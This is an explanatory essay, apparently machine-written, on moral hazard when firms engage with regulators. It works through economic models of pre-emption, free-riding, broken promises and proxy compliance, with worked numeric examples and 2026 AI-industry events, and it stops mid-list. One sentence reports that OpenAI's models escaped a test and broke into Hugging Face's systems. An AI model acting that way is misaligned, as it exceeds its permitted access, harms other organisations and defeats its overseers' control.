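# Moral hazard in corporate engagement with regulators: do firms that try to avoid a crackdown take less risk or more?

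## What is the moral hazard when a firm works with its regulator?

In economics, moral hazard means that people take more risk, or less care, because others bear part of the resulting losses and cannot fully observe their actions. Chemical plants, banks, airlines and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) all impose risks on people outside the company, and governments regulate them for that reason. Firms that expect stricter rules often make voluntary commitments, consult with officials, publish safety data or invite auditors in before the rules arrive. These dealings can lead a firm to reduce the risk it imposes on others, but they can also delay the rules and make officials more tolerant, which allows the firm to impose more risk.

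Events in the autumn of 2026 could fit either account. On 29 September the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. On the same day, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill that would have set enforceable standards for AI developers. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reported that a month later Meta, one of the six companies, told investors it would bet even more aggressively on AI.

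That order of events is weak evidence of cause and effect. Cruz did not cite the accord as his reason. He objected that the bill gave too much authority to a new safety board and the Commerce Department, and he was working on a bill of his own. Meta's plans also changed little. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the company's planned capital spending for the year at $135–145 billion, compared with $130–145 billion in July, while the combined plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fell slightly. The promise may have given the companies some leeway, or Congress might have stalled and Meta might have spent the money anyway.

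### Hidden action

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarises a standard form of the problem, which the economist Bengt Holmström set out in 1982. Several agents produce something together. Each bears the full burden of its own effort but receives only a share of the result, so it stops working when its share of the extra output no longer justifies the extra effort, which is too early for the group as a whole.

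The same arithmetic applies to a firm and the harm it may cause. Suppose that $1 million of additional testing would prevent $3 million of expected harm, and that the firm would pay for 20% of the harm through fines, lawsuits and lost customers. The testing would save society $3 million but save the firm only $600,000, so a firm that considers only its profits would skip it. The firm would run the tests unprompted if it paid for all the harm, and the regulator could order them if it could watch the testing. Moral hazard therefore arises when the firm pays for only part of the harm and the regulator cannot see the work.

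Holmström's main result is that when effort is hidden and the members of a team can only divide up what they produce, no way of dividing it generally leads them to put in the efficient amount of effort. Getting that effort requires something more, such as monitoring or penalties. A regulator can supply both, but its information limits how well its penalties work.

Moral hazard arises from hidden actions, while adverse selection arises from hidden differences between firms. A regulator running a safety scheme faces adverse selection if it cannot tell careful applicants from careless ones, and moral hazard if it cannot see what firms do after they join.

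Most people know moral hazard from insurance and bailouts, where people have less reason to avoid risk because someone else pays for the losses. *Autodeleveraging* (2025), a paper on how financial exchanges share out losses, gives the usual account that an insurer cannot cover all of a policyholder's losses without weakening the policyholder's incentive to take care. The obvious remedy is to cover less, for example with a deductible. Bank bailouts raise the same problem on a larger scale.

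Working with a regulator need not involve any such payer. People who live next to a chemical plant suffer from a leak whether or not the company has ever spoken to an official. But the company's dealings with officials can change what the regulator believes about it, and so change the regulatory threat, meaning the probability and severity of a crackdown as the firm perceives them. A crackdown is a sudden tightening of rules or enforcement, usually after harm or public alarm. The AI industry briefly experienced one in June 2026, when the US government forced the developer Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. A firm that makes itself look safer to the regulator without lowering its risk has less to fear from taking on more. A deductible doesn't solve this problem, since nobody has promised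 to cover the losses. To solve it, the regulator has to find out more about the firm or make it pay more when harm occurs.

### The forms of engagement

Engagement is any dealing with regulators beyond what the law requires. A factory that files a mandatory emissions report is complying with the law; one that publishes figures nobody asked for is engaging. The main forms are these:

- Commitments, which the firm can usually break without legal penalty. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list those of the September accord, among them internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports.
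- Consultation with officials on how rules or promises should work. The accord's signatories met members of the government's AI task force on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the result: minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.
- Disclosure of safety plans, test results or emissions data.
- Self-reporting, where the firm tells the authorities about its own faults.
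- Delegated checking, where the firm, or someone it pays, does inspection work that the regulator might otherwise do. The signatories agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of 2026.
- Lobbying, for weaker rules or for stronger ones.

A firm may also lobby for stronger rules, which seems like the opposite of avoiding a crackdown. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's AI safety law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that the company had opposed the law and made the request after its own models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The legislature had already weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

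Anthropic went further in October and circulated a draft federal bill. It would let the government block a model, with a judge's approval, if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, wrote on X that the draft was "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing House bill, AFP reported. The draft would therefore improve safety if Congress would otherwise pass nothing, but might reduce it if Congress would otherwise pass the House bill.

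Economists use "pre-emption" to mean voluntary action meant to make new regulation less likely or less strict, and they have modelled when it leaves the public better off. (Lawyers use the word for federal law overriding state law, which Anthropic's draft would also do to some extent.) Engagement does not have to be pre-emption. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that when three state legislators called on AI companies in September 2026 to negotiate a safety pact with independent verification, they wrote that they did not see it as a replacement for government action.

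### What the firm chooses and what the regulator sees

A little notation keeps the possibilities apart. The firm chooses three things:

- *v*, visible safety: the safety measures and indicators that a regulator can observe at low cost.
- *e*, substantive mitigation: work that lowers the chance or size of harm, whether or not anyone can see it.
- *k*, scale or capability: how many products, loans or uses there are, or how much the product can do.

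The regulator sees *v*, and it sees accidents when they happen. It does not see *e* directly.

Visible safety (*v*) and substantive mitigation (*e*) can overlap. The containment building around a nuclear reactor, for example, is easy to see and also holds radiation in. But a safety manual that nobody opens adds only to *v*, and an engineer who quietly delays a launch after a worrying test adds only to *e*, because the delay leaves nothing for an inspector to find. A firm engages in proxy compliance when it meets the visible requirement but does less substantive mitigation than would be best for society.

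Risk per unit, *r*, is the expected harm from one product, loan or use. It falls as *e* rises. Total risk, *R*, is that figure multiplied by the number of units:

*R* = *k* × *r*

Suppose a firm's safety work cuts risk per unit by 20%, and the firm then grows by 50%. Total risk is now 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times what it was. The firm can truthfully report that its product is safer, even though the public bears more risk. With that 20% cut, any growth above 25% raises total risk, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

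AI can grow much faster than that. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that the company's models were processing almost 32 billion tokens (fragments of text) a minute, four times as many as a year earlier, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. If each token counts as a unit, which is a crude measure, Google would have had to cut the risk per token by 75% over that year to keep total risk constant. Most of that growth came before the accord, so it is not evidence about the accord's effect.

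When *k* stands for capability, *r* may not stay constant either, since a more powerful product can do more damage each time someone uses it. A more powerful product may also be harder to check. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026) that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they do what they do. If so, a rise in *k* also makes *e* less visible.

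There is a further complication. Risk per unit is an average, and an average can hide a small chance of something terrible. Take a firm with invented numbers, which fixes many everyday faults while making its product more capable:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Units in use | 1 million | 1.2 million |
| Expected everyday harm per unit | $10 | $5 |
| Chance, per unit, of a $1 billion catastrophe | 1 in 1 billion | 2 in 1 billion |
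| Risk per unit | $11 | $7 |
| Total risk | $11 million | $8.4 million |
| Chance of at least one catastrophe | about 0.1% | about 0.24% |

Risk per unit falls by 36% and total risk by 24%, but the chance of a catastrophe more than doubles. The regulator would probably not see that increase, because everyday harm, which makes up nearly all of the accident record, drops from $10 million to $6 million, and a catastrophe is unlikely in any given year under either column.

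"More risk-taking" can therefore mean more risk per unit, more total risk or a greater chance of catastrophe, and these can move in different directions. Anyone who claims that engagement made an industry safer has to specify which one fell. For car accidents or small chemical leaks, total expected harm is usually the natural measure. Where a single event could be ruinous, the chance of that event may matter more than expected harm.

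### Joiners, non-joiners and the missing counterfactual

If everyone agreed on a measure, one could compare firms that engage with firms that do not, as people often have. EPOnline's *Study* (2008) describes research by Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides on voluntary environmental programmes, covering more than 30,000 firms, in which the firms that stayed out performed 7.7% better than those that took part. The programmes may have made their members worse by giving them cover for slacking, or firms with poor prospects may have been keener to join.

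This is the selection problem: firms that join a voluntary scheme differ from those that do not, so comparing the two does not show what the scheme did. The gap between joiners and non-joiners is a sum of two parts:

observed gap = effect of the scheme on joiners + gap that would have existed anyway

A scheme that has no effect can appear to help or harm, depending on which firms join. If the firms that join are about to replace their old boilers and will cut emissions by 15%, while the rest will cut them by 5%, the scheme appears to increase the cut by ten percentage points. If the laggards join instead, because they need the good publicity, it appears to reduce the cut by ten points.

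Both patterns are plausible. *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs*, from the research institute Resources for the Future (RFF), calls self-selection a major difficulty in evaluating any voluntary programme and points to firms that already have greater opportunities for reductions. Often the data do not allow even a crude comparison of members with non-members. Coglianese writes in *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) never collected data on trends among non-members of its Performance Track scheme, so it could not show that the scheme had led to any improvement that companies would not have made anyway. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, problems of this kind have tended to make voluntary programmes look more effective than they were.

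Researchers can use statistical methods to correct for selection. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*, designed their study of two federal programmes around this problem, since the decision to take part may be correlated with the outcome. A common approach is to model which firms join, then compare results while allowing for differences between those that join and those that don't. Matisoff (2015), in *Sources of specification errors in the assessment of voluntary environmental programs*, argues that these two-stage models may remove the effects of the mechanisms that make a programme work. For instance, if joining a scheme leads managers to monitor waste more closely, a model that treats close monitoring as something those firms already did will subtract part of the benefit.

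Even a perfect comparison of joiners with non-joiners would leave out what the government would have done without the programme. If a voluntary programme cuts pollution by 5% but heads off a law that would have cut it by 30%, pollution ends up higher than it would have been under the law. Coglianese and Nash, in *Motivating without Mandates*, conclude that the most effective voluntary programmes depend on a strong background of regulatory threats and community pressure. Some of a programme's apparent effect may therefore come from the threat, which can also push non-members to improve and so shrink the measured gap. The most persuasive studies find a setting where something outside the firms' control, such as a legal cut-off or a sudden rule change, decided who faced the programme or the threat. The September accord offers no such setting, and we can't observe what would have happened in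 the autumn of 2026 without it.

Theory suggests that whether a firm takes less risk or more depends mostly on whether the regulator can see what matters and whether the firm's own conduct changes the chance of a crackdown. If *v* is a good guide to *e*, a firm that wants to look safe has to become safer, but if *v* is a poor guide, the firm can spend on appearances and use the tolerance it gains to increase *k*. A pivotal firm, meaning one whose conduct noticeably changes the chance of a crackdown, has a reason to hold back. A small firm in a crowded industry may face the same crackdown whatever it does, because of a rival's accident or an election result, so it may prefer to expand while it still can.

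## When does the threat of regulation make firms restrain themselves?

A firm has a reason to do part of what a law would require if that can prevent the law and costs less than waiting. Economists have studied this since the early 1990s, mostly in polluting firms, so the restraint they study is usually abatement, meaning a cut in pollution. In most of their models, they assume that firms can't reverse the abatement and that everyone can see it.

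Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, set out one of the best-known versions. The threat in their model comes from consumers, who want less pollution but have to organise before they can win a law. Events run in this order:

1. Firms choose how much to abate voluntarily.
2. Consumers look at that abatement and decide whether to pay the cost of organising. If they pay, they and the firms lobby over how strict the law will be. If they don't, there is no law.
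3. Firms compete in the market, bearing the cost of whatever abatement they chose or the law requires.

Firms can predict in the first stage what consumers will do in the second. They can either abate just enough to keep consumers from organising, or do nothing and face the law. Any smaller amount of abatement wastes money, because consumers will organise anyway.

Voluntary abatement deters consumers from campaigning for regulation because it shrinks what they could win. Consumers who don't campaign keep all of the voluntary abatement, but if they campaign and win, it adds nothing to what the law would have required anyway. Maxwell and his co-authors point out that polluters deter consumers by making them better off. In textbook models of market entry, by contrast, an established company keeps a rival out by making entry less rewarding, for example by building enough capacity to fight a price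 war.

### A simplified example

The numbers here are invented, and the set-up is much simpler than the published model. There is only one firm, it does not lobby, and a consumer campaign always succeeds.

Consumers value each unit of abatement at 10. Lobbying would cost them 30 and win a mandate of 8 units, for a net gain of 80 − 30 = 50. If the firm voluntarily abates *z* units, they gain 10*z* without lobbying, so they don't lobby once the firm offers 5 units.

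Abating *z* units costs the firm *z*²/2. Five units cost it 12.5, whereas the mandate would cost it 32, so it abates.

The firm's offer depends heavily on how hard it is for consumers to organise:

| Consumers' cost of lobbying | Abatement that keeps them out | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 32 |
| 30 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 |

If lobbying cost 80, a campaign would cost consumers as much as they could gain from it. The firm would then face no threat of regulation and would stop restraining itself, even though its pollution would do as much harm as before. The firm responds to consumers' ability to organise, and to the harm only insofar as it gives them a reason to organise.

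Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, notes that this result depends on who can start the legislative process. If a regulator can ask for a law without waiting for consumers, the firm still faces a threat of legislation when consumers can't organise.

### Who gains from pre-emption

In the example, consumers end up with 50 whether they campaign or accept the firm's 5 units. The firm saves 19.5. If it offered 5.5 units instead, consumers would have 55 and the firm would pay about 15. Both would be better off than under the law, although the law would bring more abatement, at 8 units.

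Maxwell and his co-authors found conditions in their full model under which self-regulation, if it occurs, leaves nobody worse off after counting the costs of influencing policy. The intuition is that either side can refuse. Consumers can campaign for a law if the firm offers too little, and the firm can wait for the law if the offer needed to prevent a campaign is too expensive.

Whether society as a whole gains depends on the lobbying costs:

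| | Pre-emption (5 units) | Law (8 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of abatement to consumers | 50 | 80 |
| Cost to the firm | 12.5 | 32 |
| Welfare, ignoring lobbying costs | 37.5 | 48 |
| Consumers' lobbying costs | 0 | 30 |
| Welfare, counting lobbying costs | 37.5 | 18 |

Social welfare is 37.5 under pre-emption and 48 under legislation, but the legislation figure falls to 18 if the 30 in lobbying costs is subtracted. These costs should count if they represent months of work by organisers and lawyers who could have done something else. They shouldn't count if the legislature would have acted without a campaign, or if the campaign has already spent the money. Campaign contributions shouldn't count either, because they only transfer money between people; Glachant leaves them out of social welfare for this reason.

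The example also assumes that the pollution hurts only the people who might campaign. Suppose that others, perhaps across a border or too young to vote, would gain from abatement too. The firm has no reason to compensate them, because they can't threaten it. If each unit of abatement is worth more than 6.5 to these outsiders, the law is better even after counting the 30 in lobbying costs. The finding that nobody loses therefore applies only to the parties in the model, which may exclude many of the people at risk from a chemical plant or a bank failure.

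### Whether a stronger threat produces more restraint

Coglianese and Nash think that voluntary programmes work best with a strong threat behind them, and Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, lists other scholars who have argued the same. The theory supports this view when the firm and the regulator can make a deal.

Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled such deals in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). The regulator and a polluter bargain over abatement, and if they fail to agree, the legislature imposes a law with some probability. In the 1997 paper, a single firm and the regulator can always find an agreement that benefits both, and a higher probability of legislation generally raises the abatement they agree on. If the probability is high enough, they may, but won't necessarily,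 agree on the level that is best for society.

The example above shows why there is always room for a deal. If there is a 50% chance that the legislature would impose the 8-unit mandate, the public can expect 4 units on average and the firm can expect to pay 16. An agreement on 4 units would give the public the same average abatement but cost the firm only 8, because the last few units of abatement are much more expensive than the first few.

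They need not settle on 4, however. If the regulator cares about the value of abatement minus the firm's costs, the range of deals that both sides would accept looks like this:

| Probability of legislation | Average abatement without a deal | Deals both sides would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 1.3 to 4 |
| 50% | 4 | 2.8 to 5.7 |
| 75% | 6 | 4.7 to 6.9 |
| 100% | 8 | 8 |

The whole range of abatement levels that a firm and regulator could agree on rises with the probability of legislation. But the agreed level can still be lower than the public would have expected from the legislature if the firm bargains well, or higher if the regulator does. The existence of an agreement therefore doesn't show whether it raised or lowered abatement.

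An agreement doesn't show that the threat was strong, either. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that governments may use voluntary programmes as weak tools when political opposition rules out a tax on pollution. Such a government is near the top of the table, or above it, and has little to bargain with.

A firm that acts without a deal can respond to a stronger threat by cutting pollution less. Lyon and Maxwell (2004) reached this result in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* by adding to the earlier model the possibility that a campaign for a law fails. An environmental group decides whether to pay for the campaign, and the industry tries to cut pollution enough that the group decides the campaign isn't worth paying for.

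To see the effect, take the simplified example again, but let a campaign cost only 8 and succeed only some of the time:

| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Abatement needed to deter it | Cost of that abatement | Expected cost of facing the campaign | Voluntary abatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 6.4 | 20.5 | 16 | 0 |
| 90% | 7.1 | 25.3 | 28.8 | 7.1 |

If a campaign has a 15% chance of leading to a mandate, the group has little interest in campaigning, so the firm can deter it cheaply. At 90%, deterrence is expensive, but the firm still pays for it because a mandate is almost certain otherwise. Between roughly 17% and 75%, the firm risks a mandate because it would have to pay a lot to prevent something that may never happen. If a campaign costs the group 30 instead of 8, deterrence is cheaper and the firm chooses it throughout this range.

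A negotiated agreement settles the matter, so it has no such gap. After voluntary abatement, the group can accept whatever the firm has done and still campaign for the rest. To prevent that, the firm has to abate more than it would have to concede in a negotiation. In the example, at a 50% chance, the firm would need to abate 6.4 units to stop a campaign, but it wouldn't sign a deal with a regulator for more than 5.7.

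Lyon and Maxwell suggest that an issue may pass through all three ranges as public concern grows. Industry would make voluntary improvements early, stop, and start again when a law was close. If so, an industry that stops making them may still expect regulation.

They also considered an industry that doesn't know how much a campaign would cost the group. In one set of simulations, campaigns were expensive on average, and greater uncertainty raised voluntary abatement from 64% of the likely mandate to 74%, because the industry abated more in case the group's costs turned out to be low. In another set, campaigns were cheap on average, and greater uncertainty lowered abatement from 90% of the mandate to 78%, because the industry tried to deter only the groups with the highest costs. The authors conclude that people should be cautious about the conventional wisdom on strong and credible threats.

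In these models of deterrence, restraint either stops the campaign or doesn't, so a little more of it often achieves nothing. In an older model, from *Pricing by the Firm Under Regulatory Threat* (Glazer and McMillan, 1992), even a little more restraint makes regulation less likely. A monopolist sets its price, and each of several legislators then decides whether to go to the trouble of proposing a bill to regulate it. The higher the price, the more the public would gain from regulation and the more likely a bill becomes. The monopolist always charges less than it would without the threat.

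Saglam (2018), in *Self-Regulation Under Asymmetric Cost Information*, restates the model and gives a formula for the probability that at least one legislator acts:

probability of a bill = 1 − (*c*/*B*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1))

Here *B* is the benefit of regulation, *c* is a legislator's cost of proposing a bill and *N* is the number of legislators. If *B* is 100, *c* is 25 and *N* is 100, the probability that someone proposes a bill is about 75%. If the monopolist lowers its price until regulation would bring a benefit of only 50, the probability falls to about 50%. A bill is less likely when there are more legislators, because each gets the benefit no matter who proposes it and so hopes a colleague will. With only two legislators, the probabilities would be 94% and 75%.

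Saglam's contribution was to let the monopolist hide its production costs. In his simulations, it still held its price down, and a monopolist with very high costs sometimes charged less than a regulator would have allowed. The threat of regulation still restrained the monopolist because the legislators could see its output, and therefore its price, which is easier to observe than most safety work.

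### Free-riding

A firm that is alone in its industry gets the whole benefit of preventing a law. When ten firms share an industry, one firm's abatement protects all ten, so each would prefer that the other nine pay for it.

Suppose ten identical firms make up the industry in the example. Each abates half a unit, which costs it 1.25, and together they supply the 5 units that keep consumers from pressing for the mandate. The mandate would cost each firm 3.2.

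If everyone knows that consumers will campaign at anything below 5 units, free-riding is limited. A firm that drops out triggers the law and pays 3.2 instead of 1.25. Some firms could still free-ride, because seven firms could supply all 5 units for about 2.55 each, which is less than 3.2, while the other three did nothing. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) model a government that threatens to tax emissions unless an industry meets a target. They similarly found that some firms have a reason to take part even though others free-ride.

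Firms rarely know how much abatement will be enough, though. Suppose instead that the chance of a law is 55% if nobody abates and that each firm's half unit of abatement lowers it by five percentage points. A firm that acts alone lowers the chance to 50%, but its expected cost rises from 1.76 to about 2.23 because it pays for abatement even if no law passes. If all ten firms act, the chance falls to 5% and each firm's expected cost falls to about 1.35. But if nine firms abate and the tenth does nothing, the tenth's expected cost is only 0.32. Each firm does best by doing nothing, whatever the others do, so none abates and the chance of a law stays at 55%.

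When the threshold for regulation is clear, each firm contributing to the industry's restraint can see that its own conduct decides whether regulation follows. If the threshold is vague, a firm with a tenth of the industry changes the odds of regulation too little to justify the cost of restraint. A firm with most of the market might still find restraint worthwhile, so these models predict more restraint in industries that have a few large firms or a trade body that can make its members contribute.

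Segerson and Miceli found that free-riding can make a voluntary agreement less likely when several firms are involved. In *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Manzini (2000) modelled talks between a regulator and several competing firms and found that the firm most hostile to environmental control essentially determines the outcome. A regulator that needs every firm to sign may therefore get an agreement that suits the most reluctant firm.

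### Evidence that threats restrain firms

Maxwell and his co-authors tested their model on releases of toxic chemicals in US states between 1988 and 1992. They couldn't observe the threat of regulation directly, so they used membership in conservation groups as a proxy. Members of these groups are already largely organised, which should make a campaign easier and the threat stronger. Firms cut their toxic releases more in states where membership was higher, as the model predicts.

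The design covers the firms in each state whether or not they signed up to anything, so it avoids the usual selection problem.

The comparison between states has a similar problem, however. A state with many conservation group members probably also has residents who complain to factories, journalists who report on them and officials who enforce existing laws more strictly. Any of these could reduce pollution even if firms ignored the threat of future legislation. Plants also report their own releases, so the actual reductions may be smaller than the reported ones. And the test covers only the link between the threat of regulation and reductions in pollution. It can't show that firms prevented any particular law, or that the public was better off without one.

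*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, provides more direct evidence on whether voluntary action weakens the demand for laws. It reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials responded to voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined, which gives firms a reason to get free-riders to join.

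These experiments support the second stage of the model, where consumers decide whether to campaign. They give less support to its conclusion that nobody loses, which assumes people give up a campaign only when the offer is worth as much to them as the law would be, after lobbying costs. If consumers in the example settled for 3 units, they would have 30 instead of the 50 they could have won, and the firm would pay 4.5. Still, respondents in an experiment have nothing at stake, and someone who loses interest in a hypothetical law might feel differently about a real factory nearby.

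### Promises that firms can break

Lyon and Maxwell assume that voluntary abatement is an investment that the industry can't reverse. This is true of a filter on a chimney, but not of a promise to cut emissions by some future date. Glachant observes that almost all voluntary agreements are promises of this kind. The exceptions he mentions are a few legally binding agreements in the Netherlands and Belgium.

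In a model that assumes firms keep their word, the regulator and the polluter can always find an agreement that is better for society than the law. The polluter has to pay for lobbying if the matter goes to the legislature, so it will accept a stricter target to save that money.

The result disappears when the polluter can break its word. The only punishment is that the regulator then asks for the law it had held back, and the law takes time. The polluter compares the cost of keeping the promise today with the cost of the law later on:

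keep the promise if: cost of the promised abatement ≤ *δ* × cost of the law

The discount factor *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a future cost matters to the firm today. Because a later cost always matters less than an immediate one, a polluter will sign any agreement, however strict. It plans either to comply, because complying costs little, or to break the agreement and benefit from the delay.

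In the example, the firm promises 5 units at a cost of 12.5 to avoid a law that would cost it 32. It keeps the promise if *δ* is at least 0.39. If the legislature is certain to act after a broken promise, a firm that discounts the future at 10% a year complies as long as the law would arrive within about ten years. If the chance that the legislature would act is only 50%, the firm complies only if the law would arrive within about two and a half years. If the chance is below 39%, the firm breaks its promise however quickly the law would come.

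A regulator that understands this can ask for less. A firm with a *δ* of 0.25 would break a promise of 5 units but keep a promise of 4, because 4 units cost 8, a quarter of 32. In Glachant's full model, the regulator doesn't know how patient the firm is, so it sometimes sets a target low enough that even the least patient firm would meet it, and sometimes sets a higher one and accepts the risk of non-compliance.

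Lobbying complicates the choice between a voluntary agreement and a law. A legislature that gives in easily to lobbyists passes weak laws, which makes an agreement look better by comparison. But the same weak law is the punishment for breaking the agreement, so firms have less reason to comply. Glachant finds that agreements do better than laws either when the legislature resists lobbying and the polluter cares about the future, or when the legislature is easily swayed and the polluter is impatient. It is hard to treat voluntary agreements as a substitute for a functioning legislature, because the threat that enforces them has to come from that legislature.

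### Restraint that nobody can see

The models of voluntary abatement treat visible safety (*v*) and substantive mitigation (*e*) as the same thing. When the firm abates 5 units, consumers see 5 units. If they had to rely on the firm's own account, it could claim 5 units, supply 1 and pay only 0.5. If consumers believed the claim, they would get 10 instead of 50. If they knew better, they would ignore it and campaign, and a firm that expected this would have no reason to abate. Both sides would then be worse off than if the firm had abated 5.5 units and been able to prove it.

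In *Government Standards, Activists, and the Prospects for Self-Regulation*, Volden and Wiseman (2015) studied a market in which a government announces either a basic standard or a high one but can enforce only the basic one. A firm then chooses to make a high-quality or a low-quality product. Quality can mean something that buyers can't check for themselves, such as how a farmer raised a pig or how a logging company treated a forest.

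The firm makes the better product if buyers can see the quality and the cost isn't too high. It will bear a higher cost if the government has announced the high standard. When buyers can't see the quality, the firm makes the low-quality product whatever the government has announced. Cavaliere (1999), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation*, similarly found that moral hazard keeps quality low when a monopolist's customers can't observe how green its products are. A firm that expects to deal with the same customers repeatedly may behave better to build a reputation.

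Volden and Wiseman then add an activist who can pay to investigate the firm and publish what it finds. The activist can't fine the firm, sue it or call in the government, but the information it publishes can reduce the firm's sales. The prospect of an investigation can be enough to make the firm choose high quality. In the 1980s, the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, publicised evidence that the tuna brand Starkist's fishing practices were killing dolphins. The practices were legal and the company had made no explicit promise about dolphins, but the campaign damaged it because it sold its tuna as wholesome family food. Timber companies did make green claims in the same period, and in 1991 the British arm of the World Wildlife Fund reported that several were misleading or false.

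In the model, activists are more likely to make firms restrain themselves when they are more zealous and when the government has announced a high standard, even one it can't enforce. Firms with strong brands or sceptical customers are also more likely to restrain themselves, because an unflattering report would hurt them more. A company that sells solvents to other manufacturers has less of a public image to protect, so it would probably fear inspectors more than activists.

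## Why can a firm look safe without being safer?

A regulator that can't see most of a firm's safety work may reward the part it can see. It might inspect a plant less often because the company keeps good records, or approve a product sooner because the test results look good. The firm then has a reason to move money and staff towards whatever gets rewarded, possibly away from work that prevents more harm.

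*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies the same problem in employment, where a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Its first example is a school that pays teachers according to test scores. Critics of such schemes argue that teachers will drill the basic skills the tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The paper also mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography students the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating.

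### Whether visible safety displaces other work

A firm can face the teacher's choice. Suppose the same staff do both the visible safety work (*v*) and the substantive mitigation (*e*), so that the cost depends only on the total:

cost = (*v* + *e*)²/2

Each unit of *v* earns the firm goodwill from the regulator worth 3. Each unit of *e* is worth only 2, because the firm would pay for only part of the harm that unit prevents. An extra hour of work costs the same on either, so the firm spends every hour on visible safety and produces 3 units of *v* and no *e*.

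If the regulator had not rewarded visible safety, the firm would have done 2 units of *e* to protect itself. If *v* is only paperwork, the reward has made the public less safe. This is an example of backfiring, in which a safety rule leaves final safety lower than it would be without the rule.

The result depends on how the two tasks affect each other's cost. A more general version adds a term for this:

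cost = *v*²/2 + *e*²/2 + *g* × *v* × *e*

When *g* is 1, this is the same as the first formula, and each task gets fully in the other's way. When *g* is negative, each task makes the other cheaper. With the same rewards as before, the firm's mitigation is:

| How the tasks interact | *g* | *e* with no reward for *v* | *e* with a reward of 3 for *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete fully | 1 | 2 | 0 |
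| They compete partly | 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| They are independent | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| They help each other | −0.5 | 2.67 | 4.67 |

Holmström and Milgrom derived a formula for the best reward in this kind of situation. Suppose a unit of visible safety is worth 1 to the public in itself, a unit of mitigation is worth 10, and the regulator measures *v* accurately. Adapted to this example, the formula gives a best reward of 1 − 8*g*. If the tasks are independent, the best reward is 1, which is what visible safety is worth in itself. If they help each other, the best reward is 5, because each unit of *v* also brings more *e*. If they compete even partly, the formula gives a negative number, and the regulator should offer no reward.

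That calculation assumes that the reward does not harm the public. If a regulator rewards visible safety by tolerating more growth, the growth adds risk, so the best reward would be smaller than calculated.

Gas detectors around a chemical plant probably belong in the last row of the table. An inspector can count them, and engineers can use them to find leaks, which makes each repair cheaper. Maintenance logs can work the same way if engineers use them to decide what to fix. A long safety report is more likely to belong in one of the first two rows, especially if writing it takes engineers away from looking for leaks.

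The same measure can make a firm safer or only make it look safer, depending on how the firm uses it. Engineers can use a product test early to find faults and fix the causes. But if they tune the product to the test instead, as carmakers did when they programmed engines to run cleaner during emissions tests, the regulator learns little from a good result. Banks can similarly move into risks that their reported ratios don't capture.

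Holmström and Milgrom prove a stronger result about a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure care, and a job done with no care is worth nothing. The best contract is a fixed fee, because any bonus for finishing on time would draw all of the builder's attention to speed.

This result holds only if the builder will take some care without extra pay. A regulator that ignores visible safety likewise relies on the safety work the firm would do anyway because of lawsuits, insurance premiums or its engineers' professional standards. If the firm would do no such work unprompted, rewarding visible safety can't displace hidden work.

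An employer can also encourage a task by restricting the activities that compete with it. In the model, an office worker whose performance is hard to measure should have less freedom to do private business at work than a salesperson on commission. Similarly, a regulator that can't see *e* could limit scale or capability (*k*) directly. A firm could also give the visible and hidden tasks to different people, so that the engineer who does repairs doesn't neglect them to write reports.

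### Stopping at the visible minimum

A firm can do too little mitigation even if visible safety doesn't compete with it for staff or money. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a vendor that makes an AI system, a deployer that uses it, such as a hospital or a bank, and a regulator. Events run in this order:

1. The vendor chooses how much visible safety and how much mitigation to provide. Visible safety here means auditability, or how easily outsiders can check the system.
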